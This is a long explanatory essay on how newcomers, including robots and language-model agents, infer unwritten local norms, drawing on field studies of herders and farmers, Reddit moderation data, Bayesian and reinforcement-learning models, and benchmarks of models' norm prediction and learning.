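The Turkana, nomadic herders in Kenya, organise raids without a central political authority. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) studied a representative sample of 88 recent raids. The raiding parties contained several hundred warriors, who were not kin and did not deal with each other daily. Each risked death for benefits that others would share. They concluded that the Turkana sustain this cooperation at least partly by punishing free-riders.

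Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, asked why the Turkana bother to punish people who violate norms. Adults in one of about two dozen Turkana territorial sections heard short stories about norm violations and judged the characters. They disapproved of characters who failed to punish a violation and of those who punished irresponsibly. Norms about how to enforce other norms are called metanorms. They may solve the free-rider problem because people who leave punishment to others face disapproval, although judgments about stories are weaker evidence than how people act when a neighbour deserts.

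Later work looked at who can change the norms. Hadfield, Mathew and Mwangi (2024), in *Normative Infrastructure Supports Within-Group Adaptation Among the Turkana*, presented results from similar stories with 202 people. A fuller 2025 study by Mathew, Hadfield and colleagues found that Turkana elders can classify new situations but have little or no power to change long-standing norms, which are settled by common opinion.

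The same person can therefore have the authority to decide one question but only provide evidence on another. If an elder rules on something the community has never faced, an agent could reasonably treat the ruling as settling the matter. If he says that an old norm no longer applies, the agent should check whether anyone else agrees.

### Norms without community punishment

Some norms persist for reasons other than third-party punishment. The Derung, subsistence farmers in southwestern China, farm together and divide the harvest equally among the households that sent workers. Minhua Yan explains in ASU News' *New research* (2025) that a household that sends two people gets the same share as one that sends one. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, found that the Derung dislike this norm and expect no social sanctions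 for departing from it. They seem to follow it mainly because it is the tradition. A newcomer might therefore never see anyone punished for dividing the crop differently.

Among the Mentawai of Indonesia, people pay penalties, but the community as a whole may not be enforcing them. In *How justice works in a small-scale society*, Singh and Garfield found that people in disputes turned to influential shamans and elders. Many of these shamans and elders were uninvolved in the dispute, but people did not seem to choose them for their neutrality. The paper attributes social order there more to families bargaining over how to treat each other than to collective enforcement. A penalty there may reflect what it took to reconcile two families, and an observer could easily mistake it for a general norm.

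### Reddit's missing comments

Online forums can keep records of their sanctions, which villages rarely do. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied 2.8 million comments that volunteer moderators removed over ten months from 100 of the largest communities on Reddit. For each community, they trained a program to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then compared the programs' predictions on the same comments and read samples to see what the comments had in common.

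"The Internet's Hidden Rules", a study of comments removed by Reddit moderators, found norms at three scales. Moderators in nearly all the communities removed some kinds of comment, such as racist abuse and personal attacks. Other norms were shared by groups of related communities, and some were specific to one or a few. An agent that had learned only the site-wide norms would avoid the worst offences everywhere but could still break a local norm in its first comment.

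The method infers norms from what moderators do, so it cannot establish what ordinary members think. Moderators may remove a comment that most members would have tolerated, and they miss others that members dislike. The researchers also had much more to learn from than a newcomer does, because they could read the removed comments, whereas someone who visits the page later sees a gap at most. Even the person who wrote the comment may not learn that it was removed unless a moderator tells them.

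### When the arrangement fails

In the cases where informal enforcement works well, people expect to deal with each other again. They can see what others do, or soon hear about it, and they know who belongs to the group and who can be shut out of it. Alanya's fishers have all these advantages. Reddit has fewer, since a banned user may be able to return under another name. It also relies on moderators who can delete what they don't like.

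Having other reasons to cooperate also helps informal norms form peacefully. In *De Facto and De Jure Property Rights*, Alston, Harris and Mueller (2009) compared nineteenth-century frontiers where settlers claimed land before any government could protect their claims. Informal rights emerged fairly peacefully in Australia and the United States, where settlers had reasons to organise collectively. On Brazil's coffee frontier they had fewer such reasons, and claimants resorted to periodic violence or hired enforcers. On all three frontiers, the later move to formal titles caused actual or potential conflict because governments did not enforce the titles well enough, so one person could have the legal right to land that another occupied.

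A dispute in the highlands of East Pokot, Kenya, shows that repeated dealings, visible conduct and known membership may still not be enough. *Pastoralism and Land-Tenure Change in Kenya* (Greiner, 2016) draws on a year of fieldwork there, including three land cases that Greiner followed in person. The land is legally communal, and herders once moved across it freely. From the 1980s, more of them settled and planted crops, usually after asking a chief or the elders for permission. As the population grew and good land became scarce, people began to fence plots and treat them as private property.

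Samuel, a respected elder, had farmed his plot since the mid-1970s. In 2010 members of the large Kasait clan told him to leave, because their father had lived there for some years in the 1960s. The clan had already evicted two people from nearby land, one by threatening violence and the other through a local court. Samuel asked at public meetings what would happen if everyone claimed the places where their nomadic forefathers had camped.

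The elders arranged a hearing under an acacia tree. Samuel brought about a dozen clansmen, and the Kasait arrived in a large crowd with clubs and fighting sticks. Samuel's supporters fled to the district officer's headquarters. The elders persuaded the crowd to hand its weapons to the police, and the hearing went ahead under armed guard.

Everyone in this dispute knew who the parties were and could see who was farming the plot, but they lacked a shared classification of which claim was valid. Samuel's claim rested on long occupation and the Kasait's on descent, and the community had not needed to rank one above the other while land was plentiful. The elders could calm a crowd, but Greiner concludes that customary institutions could not give people secure rights to land. Large clans and local elites gained most from this insecurity, while women and people with little influence were most at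 risk of losing their homes. Most local people wanted the state to step in, but it did not secure their rights either, because its law did not recognise private plots there.

Fitzpatrick (2006), in *Evolution and Chaos in Property Rights Systems*, argues that this kind of failure is common. In Fitzpatrick's account, where state law competes with local norms, rival claimants appeal to different authorities, none of which may be strong enough to exclude the others. Rising land values can then produce a free-for-all instead of the clear property rights that economists have often expected to emerge because such rights become more worth having. Dealings with outsiders can also weaken the norms that once held a group together.

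Elders sometimes turn to the state for enforcement. *Co-opting the Elders* describes Ensminger's return in 1987, after six years away, to the Orma, another group of East African herders. She found that their elders had given up considerable authority to the state in return for enforcement of new grazing rights.

An agent in East Pokot would have faced competing norms about land. An agent that worked for the Kasait and learned from them would have concluded that land rights follow descent, while one that worked for Samuel would have concluded that land belongs to whoever has farmed it. Either agent could have found many local people who agreed with it.

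### What a newcomer can observe

| Setting | Evidence of the norm | Why it is hard to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin manufacturers | Accepted cancellations, complaints, fewer repeat orders | Lost orders come late and may have other causes |
| Grain merchants | Tolerance in daily trade, strictness in arbitration | The strict norms rarely appear while relations are good |
| Alanya fishers | An immediate objection from whoever has the spot that day | Little is unclear to someone who knows the rota |
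| Turkana herders | Punishment of deserters, disapproval of those who don't punish | Elders' rulings do not settle old norms |
| Derung farmers | The same equal division every harvest | No sanction follows, and people privately dislike the norm |
| Reddit communities | Removed comments | The removal hides the example, often without a reason |
| East Pokot | Threats, hearings and evictions | A successful threat may show power and no shared norm |

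Feedback is by far the best in Alanya, because objections there are quick, public and clearly about one act. Elsewhere, much of the feedback never reaches the offender. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* found that people in richer countries tended to rate gossip as more appropriate and physical confrontation as less appropriate. Gossip is especially hard for a newcomer to learn from, because people share it with others instead. A purchasing agent, human or AI, that insisted on the letter of every contract might hear no complaints. Suppliers would talk among themselves, and during a shortage months later, the agent might find that they had nothing to spare.

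## Inferring a norm from behaviour and sanctions

A purchasing agent that hears no complaints from suppliers may have broken no norm, or the suppliers may be complaining only to each other. To learn from their silence, the agent has to compare how likely silence would be if a norm existed with how likely it would be if none did. Bayesian inference is the standard way to do this. A learner gives each possible norm a starting probability, called a prior, and raises or lowers it after each observation according to how well the norm predicted what happened.

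### Learning rules from what others pass up

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes simulated agents that learn norms by watching others, without sanctions. Each agent assumes the others pursue their own interests but keep to a shared set of norms, so when another agent passes up something it would obviously want, the observer infers that a norm may be the reason.

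The agents live among apple trees beside a river. They earn reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly where few are left or when the river is dirty. A learner starts with a list of 68 candidate norms. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on stepping onto a square that has apples and lies in someone else's territory. Others are obligations, which have a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The learner then repeats three operations:

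1. **Likelihood.** For each candidate norm v, it works out how another agent would act in situation s if that agent knew v and planned around it. The probability of action a is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the total reward the other agent can expect after a, less the cost of breaking v. Better actions are more likely, but mistakes remain possible.
2. **Update.** It multiplies its old belief in v by the probability that v gave to the action it saw, then rescales the result. It does this for each norm separately, as if no other norm existed, because there are far too many combinations of 68 norms to check.
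3. **Planning.** Ideally, it would subtract from the reward for each action the cost of every norm the action might break, weighted by the probability that the norm exists. In practice, it either follows every norm whose probability passes a threshold, or draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follows them for a while and draws again.

In the main experiment, one Bayesian learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier systems that learned norms by trial and error needed millions. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian learner, because it started with a good model of its world and a list of possible norms that included the correct ones.

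It also learned many norms that did not exist. By the end, it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it was at least 95% sure of were real. That share had fallen from 47% a quarter of the way through, so further watching made the problem worse. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% of the norms it was sure of were real.

Some of these errors came from coincidence. The experienced agents cleaned the river so regularly that it rarely got very dirty, and the learner inferred that nobody was allowed to move when it was more than 55% polluted. Other errors came from judging each norm separately. Evidence for a rule about one pollution level also counted towards a nearly identical rule about another, and the learner did not take into account that one of them was enough to explain all the evidence.

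The learner made the opposite mistake about a farmer's obligation to pay a cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner in order to pay and often failed, so after 300 steps the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4. It could not distinguish a norm that people try but fail to follow from one that doesn't exist.

Obligations were generally harder to learn than prohibitions. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave agents limited lifespans and replaced the dead with newcomers, the group passed on a prohibition against picking too many apples even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but lost its obligations even when agents lived for 600. Everyone constantly demonstrates a prohibition that applies to the whole group, but a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. A care robot would probably have the same difficulty learning what the home expects of its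 only night porter.

The method also assumes that everyone being observed already knows the norms. Three learners who started with no norms and watched only each other still converged on a shared set, many of which served no purpose. This happened because each learner treated the others' tentative attempts to comply as evidence that a norm existed.

### The front lift before nine

The same calculation can include sanctions. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a block of flats with a front lift and a back lift. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to there being a norm against using the front lift before nine. If the norm exists, residents avoid the front lift at that hour 95% of the time; if not, they avoid it 50% of the time. Someone who uses it then gets a rebuke 30% of the time if the norm exists and 1% of the time if it doesn't, perhaps from a neighbour in a bad mood.

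The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the norm exists divided by its probability if it doesn't. Each row below starts again from a probability of 0.2.

| What the robot observes | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents avoid the front lift ten times | (0.95/0.50)¹⁰ ≈ 613 | 153 | 99.4% |
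| The robot uses it once and gets a rebuke | 0.30/0.01 = 30 | 7.5 | 88% |
| The robot uses it five times and nobody objects | (0.70/0.99)⁵ ≈ 0.18 | 0.044 | 4% |

The ten avoidances look like overwhelming evidence because the calculation treats them as independent. If they all came from one man who dislikes the front lift, they would count for little more than a single avoidance, which raises the belief only to 32%.

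How strongly a rebuke supports the norm depends on who received it. If the robot was rebuked for using the lift, only the rebuke is evidence, because the robot's own ride provides no information about the norm. If the robot saw a resident use the lift and get rebuked, the ride is evidence against the norm, because residents are ten times as likely to use the lift if there is no norm. Together, the resident's ride and the rebuke multiply the odds that the norm exists by 3, and the robot's belief rises only to 43%.

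### Telling a habit from a norm

The robot has so far considered only two possibilities, that the norm exists or that residents don't care which lift they use. A third is that they prefer the back lift before nine because it is nearer the car park. Suppose the robot also gives this habit a prior of 0.2, leaving 0.6 for no pattern, and expects the habit to produce the same 95% avoidance as the norm.

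After ten avoidances, the robot would be nearly certain that there was a pattern, but would give the norm and the habit a probability of about 50% each. Further avoidances could not distinguish the two, because both predict avoidance equally well. One rebuke would then raise the probability of the norm to 97%, whereas five rides without a rebuke would instead lower it to 15%. A robot that had never considered the habit would still give the norm a probability of 96% after the same ten avoidances and five quiet rides.

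This is a more serious problem than getting a number slightly wrong, since no amount of data will correct a learner that has left out the true explanation. It is still reasonable to treat common behaviour as a clue to what people approve of. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites research in which the behaviours adults approved of were also more common. But the paper also argues that much enforcement may be very simple: people feel good when they see something familiar and are friendlier to whoever is doing it, and they feel bad and are less friendly when they see something unfamiliar.

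A delivery robot is unfamiliar wherever it goes, so residents may scowl at it for that reason alone. If they do so on 5% of its rides, whether or not there is a norm, such a rebuke should raise the robot's belief that a norm exists to 60%, not 88%. The robot would do better to watch how residents treat each other.

### Why silence says little

A single quiet ride lowers the robot's belief from 20% to 15%, while a single rebuke raises it to 88%. It takes about ten quiet rides to cancel one rebuke. How much silence means depends on how often people would have objected:

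| Chance of a rebuke if the norm exists | Belief after five quiet rides | Belief after one rebuke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | Almost 0% | 96% |
| 30% | 4% | 88% |
| 10% | 13% | 71% |
| 5% | 17% | 56% |

If nearly every violation of a norm draws an objection, as at Alanya, five days without an objection would practically rule out the norm. If only one violation in twenty draws an objection, those five days hardly count as evidence against it. A lack of objections is no evidence against a norm like the Derung's equal division of the harvest, which people follow without expecting sanctions.

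The robot should estimate how often it would notice a sanction, which may be much less often than people impose one. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained agents that had access to every sanctioning event in their simulated community. Few newcomers have such access. If two thirds of the objections to the robot's behaviour go to the building manager instead of the robot, it will notice a rebuke after 10% of violations. After five rides without a rebuke, its belief in the norm should be 13%, but if it assumes that it hears every objection, its belief will fall to 4% and it will keep doing what people object to.

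### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a person's goal from their actions. In a related family of methods, called inverse constraint learning, the system is given the goal and infers what the person was not allowed to do. It looks for the restriction that best explains why skilled people did not take the easier route.

Suppose a courier who cared only about speed would use the front lift for 60% of early deliveries. The robot watches human couriers make ten early deliveries, and none uses the front lift. If the front lift is forbidden, couriers have to use the routes that would otherwise account for 40% of deliveries, so each of those routes becomes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely. The ten observed deliveries together become 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, times as likely. In general, if a constraint rules out a share m of what unconstrained people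 would do, n demonstrations that comply with it become (1/(1 − m))ⁿ times as likely. Demonstrations provide no evidence for a ban on something nobody would have done anyway, because m is zero.

This inference works only if the robot is right about what couriers want. Suppose schoolchildren crowd the front lift so much that, even without a ban, a courier in a hurry would use it for only 5% of early deliveries. The same ten demonstrations are then only 1.7 times as likely under a ban as without one. A robot that is slightly wrong about convenience can therefore think it has strong evidence of a prohibition. A single courier using the front lift would also disprove a strict ban, so a practical version of the method has to allow for occasional violations.

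The method also doesn't show why an option was unavailable. A norm, a clause in the couriers' contract and a locked door could all produce the same ten deliveries. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the uselessness of some arrow-making steps as one clue that the Awá follow rules, but they consider the mockery of the man with bright feathers better evidence. Mockery makes a physical barrier a less likely explanation, because people rarely mock someone for getting past one.

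### Learning by trial and punishment

An agent can also learn norms without representing them, by doing less of whatever came before a punishment. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents started with no concept of rules, punishments or the berries in their environment. Each agent saw only coloured pixels and learned by adjusting the many internal numbers of its own neural network to collect more reward.

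In each episode of 1,000 steps, eight agents looked for berries worth four points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, each berry it ate was worth only one point. By then it had usually eaten many others, so it was very hard to work out which berry had caused the drop. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

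Agents could also fire a beam at each other, which cost the shooter 20 points and the target 35. The experimenters compared three conditions:

| Condition | What was taboo | What happened to an agent that broke a taboo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry | It changed colour in the eyes of others, who gained 15 points for hitting it |
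| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and one harmless berry | The same |

An offender could not see its own change of colour. It had to learn that it had broken a rule from how others reacted.

Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, because punishment usually came much sooner than the poison's effect. Once they had learned, the group earned more than it did without rules, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

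Surprisingly, the group did even better for part of the training when a harmless berry was also taboo. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found higher group earnings in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the result for the sixth is not statistically significant after correcting for ten comparisons. They trace the advantage to the order in which agents acquired skills. Agents first stopped shooting at innocent agents, then got better at punishing offenders, and only then learned to avoid taboo berries. The second taboo gave them more offenders to practise on, and because punishing is much the same skill whatever the offence, this practice also helped them enforce the rule about poison.

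The evidence for this explanation is good but uneven. Among 15 populations that had only the important rule, those with more punishment early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with both rules, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance. Köster and colleagues also took agents out of training and placed each one alone with one berry or one offender. Agents trained with both rules avoided the poison more and punished the offender faster, so they had learned something that did not depend on the group around them.

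The experimenters chose the taboos, identified every offender correctly and rewarded agents for punishing, so the results do not explain why anyone would punish. They are more useful for showing that agents learn quickly when punishment is swift and certain, though most human sanctions are slow and uncertain.

Trial and error is also a poor way for a newcomer to learn. Agents broke the taboo repeatedly during the first fifth of training, which took 200 million steps, and a care home would remove the robot long before then.

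### How pointless rules help a newcomer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the term "silly rule" for an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as the Awá's norm about feather colour. They stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. They also propose that silly rules, apart from any value as practice, give people an easy way to tell whether their community still enforces its rules.

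In one model of a group, members know the rules but not how many of them would punish a violation. Each interaction has a potential victim and a bystander, and a would-be offender complies if the bystander is someone who punishes. Under an important rule, the victim gains one point if the bystander would punish a violation and loses one if not. Staying in the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers, ignoring the small loss that punishers take to show they are willing. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses points but still learns whether the bystander would punish.

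Each member estimates the share of punishers as α/(α + β), adding one to α for every punisher met and one to β for every non-punisher. A member who starts with α = 30 and β = 20 estimates 60%, and meeting one bystander who doesn't punish lowers this only to 59%. A member who starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8 also estimates 60%, but the same bystander lowers this to 40%. Newcomers are roughly in this second position, as is everyone after some upheaval. If nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, a member in this position can observe about ten bystanders for every interaction in which much is at stake.

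Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members at each setting. In one case, members were unsure about each other, 60% of them punished, and showing willingness to punish was only a slight burden. About 75% of the groups in which silly rules governed nine in ten interactions lasted 250 rounds, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members or collapsed. When only 40% of members punished, the group was no longer worth belonging to, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was the better outcome. Silly rules burdened the group without helping it when members were already confident about each other.

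The simulation suggests how the delivery robot could estimate the share of violations that residents rebuke, which its calculation assumed was 30%. If the building also has a fussy norm about which way to face a doormat, the robot can watch what happens to people who break it. It might learn how readily residents rebuke each other without having to break a norm that matters. This works only if residents enforce both norms about equally, which the robot would have to check. The simulation does not show that silly rules make norms themselves easier to discover, because its members knew the rules.

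The robot should also take the distinction between important and silly rules into account when it sets its priors for another building. Silly rules can vary between communities for no reason, while important ones tend to vary only for a reason. A norm against blocking the fire exit will therefore probably hold in the new building, but the norm about the front lift may not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a system which treats every enforced rule as equally important will ordinarily do fine, but will do badly when it cannot follow them all. For example, it might break a rule about fire exits as readily as one about doormats.

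### Completing a learned pattern

A robot built on a language model does not have to start with a list of candidate rules. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people don't use such a list either. They suggest that a person acts by completing a pattern, much as a language model predicts the next words of a text. The person in effect asks what is going on, what their role is, and how someone in that role usually behaves.

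The answers come partly from the network that completes the patterns. Long experience has shaped this network, so it supplies norms that people follow without thinking and often cannot state. The rest comes from memories of particular events. The paper's example is a hungry woman called Alice who sees an apple and a banana. She already follows the norm of not eating the plate, without being told. She would normally eat the apple, but if she remembers that a friend asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana.

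Köster's agents learned from the points they lost when sanctioned, whereas Leibo and colleagues treat a sanction as information from other people that changes which action seems likely. Someone who was not the target can therefore learn from it too. If a woman tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears it, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should act. Similarly, a robot could remember that a resident scolded a courier at half past eight and take the back lift the next morning.

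In one theory, behaviour is normative when a widely shared pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The theory suggests tests for an AI agent. Researchers could replace the agent's memories of people using one of two lifts with memories of people using the other, and check whether the agent's own choice of lift changes. They could then add memories of people being scolded and check whether the scolded behaviour becomes less likely.

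The theory explains how an agent could pick up a norm that no one can put into words, which a learner choosing among 68 written rules could never do. It is weaker as an account of how a newcomer learns, because the paper only conjectures that new arrivals will adopt existing norms by observing sanctions. The theory is also mainly about norms among strangers across a whole culture, which are much broader than a norm about one building's lift.

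An agent that completes patterns would follow a habit as readily as a norm, because precedent influences it in both cases. Often the harm is small, as when the robot loses a minute by taking the back lift for no reason. But the agent may have no explicit probability for the norm, so its operator cannot easily check whether it gave too much weight to five quiet rides. Where local practice is the opposite of what is usual elsewhere, the agent will tend to follow the pattern it learned in training until it remembers enough local examples. Alice, for example, would need an explicit memory that this particular plate was edible.

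Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than theories in which people maximise a reward, because it does not have to assume what people want. This is debatable, since their theory assumes a network that already contains most of a culture. The argument matters less for someone building an agent, because language models come with such a network.

### Scoring a learner across communities

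Testing an agent in only one community could mislead its designers about how well it has learned local norms, because its habits might happen to suit that community. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore define normative competence over a range of possible communities.

They describe a community, θ, by three things: a classification C, which labels each action in each situation as permissible or not; a sanctioning scheme, which determines how members respond to violations; and the way members normally behave, π\*. All three are assumed to be stable. The agent does not know which community it has entered, but it knows roughly how common the different kinds are. Write V(π, θ) for what an agent with strategy π achieves in community θ after sanctions, and V\*(θ) for what it could achieve if it knew everything about θ from the start. The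 agent is ε-competent if

average over communities of [V\*(θ) − V(π, θ)] ≤ ε

A smaller ε means a more competent agent, because it loses less by having to learn the norms.

Normative compliance has its own measure, sanction regret. Let C be 1 for an impermissible action and 0 for a permissible one. Sanction regret is then

expected total of C under the agent's strategy − expected total of C under π\*

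with later actions counting slightly less than earlier ones.

Some norms limit how competent any agent can be. Suppose half of all buildings have the front-lift norm, and the robot can find out whether a building has it only by using the lift and seeing whether anyone objects. The robot will make 100 early deliveries. Using the front lift saves one minute each time, while a rebuke is as bad as losing ten minutes. For simplicity, suppose also that using the lift always draws a rebuke where the norm exists and never does elsewhere.

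Compared with always taking the back lift, a robot that knew whether each building had the norm would save 100 minutes in buildings without it and neither save nor lose time in the others. A robot that doesn't know should try the front lift on its first delivery. In buildings without the norm, it also saves 100 minutes. In buildings with the norm, it gains one minute, loses ten and then switches to the back lift, for a net loss of nine minutes. Since the two kinds of building are equally likely, it falls short of the robot that knew by an average of 4.5 minutes, and no strategy can do better without knowing the norm in advance. A robot that always takes the back lift falls short by an average of 50 minutes.

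Sanction regret ranks these two robots the other way round. The cautious one never breaks the norm, while the curious one breaks it once in half of all buildings, so its regret is 0.5 if residents never break it. Which robot is preferable depends on how a violation affects other people, which neither score measures. Riding the wrong lift once is acceptable for the sake of learning the norm, but entering a shrine to find out whether outsiders are allowed in might not be.

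The limit of 4.5 minutes holds only if the robot has no other way to learn the norm. A robot that saw a courier being rebuked, or asked the caretaker, could avoid this limit. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suspect that high competence is possible in real communities because they have so many rules to learn from and institutions to consult.

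## How well current language-model agents learn unfamiliar norms

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about weddings, bus rides and job interviews, so agents built on them start with information about many norms. In tests, models predict familiar American norms very well. In late 2026, researchers also began to test whether models can learn a norm that no text mentions. Models often fail to learn an arbitrary local norm from the agents around them.

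### What models know from text

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to predict the average rating of each scenario. Its predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any participant's own ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were slightly less accurate, but each came closer to the average ratings than at least 96% of participants.

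The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average opinion while the participants gave their own. Someone who doesn't mind selfies in church, but knows that most people object to them, is counted as inaccurate. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a 2026 follow-up, compared six models with 320 people's estimates of the norms, and the models were still clearly more accurate than the average person.

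The models tended to err in the same direction. For example, Americans rated reading in church 6.4, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, and two of the other three models also predicted too low a rating. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymn books and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service.

Models are much less accurate at predicting how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared the predictions of four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The models predicted the average rating in each society. The differences they predicted between societies were, on average, less than half as large as those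 in the survey.

The models were also poor at predicting which societies would be stricter about a given scenario. Across societies, the correlation between predictions and survey results averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Results varied widely by behaviour, and GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so training data contains more about them.

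Prompting the models in the local language helped a little. But none of the four predicted the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic. The survey samples were mostly students, which might have made the models look worse than they are. But even when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the students' ratings.

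The models also rated the scenarios with no society named. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to their ratings for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. An agent with no information about where it is will therefore probably start from something like American norms, or at least a model's approximation of them.

A norm that exists in only one workplace, such as the care home's snack queue, is even harder to learn. An agent needs to know how that workplace differs from others, and models underestimate such differences even between countries, which people have written about at length. General knowledge still gives the agent a sensible starting guess, since many local norms are ordinary.

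### Fifty arbitrary norms

Li and colleagues released NormGym in November 2026 and designed it so that general knowledge would be almost no help. A newcomer moves around a grid laid out as a café, with five to nine other agents. It has two goals, such as reaching a seat and then leaving. Simple planning programs control the other agents, all but one of which follow a hidden norm. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on it for one step, visible to everyone. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation, so it can never come out ahead by breaking the norm.

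The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, the model receives a picture of the café and a list of positions, chooses a move, and writes down its best guess at the norm with a confidence score. The experimenters then freeze the last guess and test the model in three new episodes in the café and three in another setting, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A model passes only if it reaches both goals without a violation.

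The 50 norms fall into four families, and the two best models differed a good deal between them:

| Family | Example of a norm | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Procedure | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| Coordination | The queue starts one step to the left, then runs straight back from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% |
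| Allocation | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door | 30.3% | 48.5% |
| All 50 norms | | 55.3% | 44.0% |

These success rates are for the café, and they fell only slightly in the other settings, to 51.3% for Opus 5 and 40.7% for Sol, so what the models had learned did not depend on one floor plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 24.0% of the café tests, and none of four small open models passed more than 3.3%. Each model had only one learning run per norm and used the resulting guess in all three café tests. Each model's score therefore rests on 50 learning attempts, and some of the gap between Opus 5 and Sol could be luck.

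The agents' main difficulty was learning the norms. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals if norm violations are ignored, and Sol passed about twice as many tests when it was told the norm as when it had to work it out.

The human score of 88.0% is harder to interpret because it counts only the best performance on each norm. Li and colleagues scored it this way to check that the tasks were solvable. Fifty people each attempted two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. If every attempt either succeeded or failed, independently of the others, people with a success rate of just 41% would produce a best-of-four score of 88%. People can clearly solve most of these tasks, but the score doesn't establish that the average person would beat Opus 5.

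Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks from scratch by trial and error, for a million steps per norm. Without penalties, the networks reached nearly all their goals in the café but mostly did not follow the norm. With penalties for violations and collisions, they reached at most 16% of their goals. In about a fifth of the test episodes they only waited, which avoids breaking an unknown norm but would make a care robot useless.

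### Learning mostly from their own violations

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then largely stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses. Li and colleagues found that guesses improved most after the model's own violations, less after violations by other agents, and hardly at all after others complied. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on a mixture of watching and their own mistakes.

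In one NormGym run, Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another social group. Every violation in NormGym draws a red cross, so one such move without a red cross was enough to refute the guess. Other agents made 173 of these moves over the next 56 steps, and none drew a red cross. Sol gave up the guess only when one of its own moves drew a sanction.

The set-up may explain part of this. The prompt included a record of the model's last ten steps, which showed whether it had received a red cross, and a separate list of up to five of its older violations. It also included a written notice when the model had just been sanctioned. Sanctions on other agents appeared only as red crosses in the current picture, so the model could remember them later only if it had mentioned them in its own notes. Recording everyone's sanctions in the same way would show how much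 of the difference comes from the models. Some difference would probably remain, because Sol didn't need a record to notice that no red crosses appeared step after step.

The models' final guesses also contained many invented norms. Li and colleagues used Sol to split each guess into separate claims and compare them with the true norm. Opus 5 often made four or more claims, of which 43% were invented requirements and 29% restated the task. For one norm about queueing, it described the queue correctly but added a required route to the exit and several off-limits areas. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner made the same kind of mistake. These additions did not lower a model's score unless they stopped it from finishing, but in a real café they would make an agent awkward to have around.

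Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. In one training exercise, the model had to choose a move that complied with the norm. In another, it had to judge whether another agent's move had broken it. Training on both exercises raised the success rate from 0 to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes. No other version of the training produced more than two successes.

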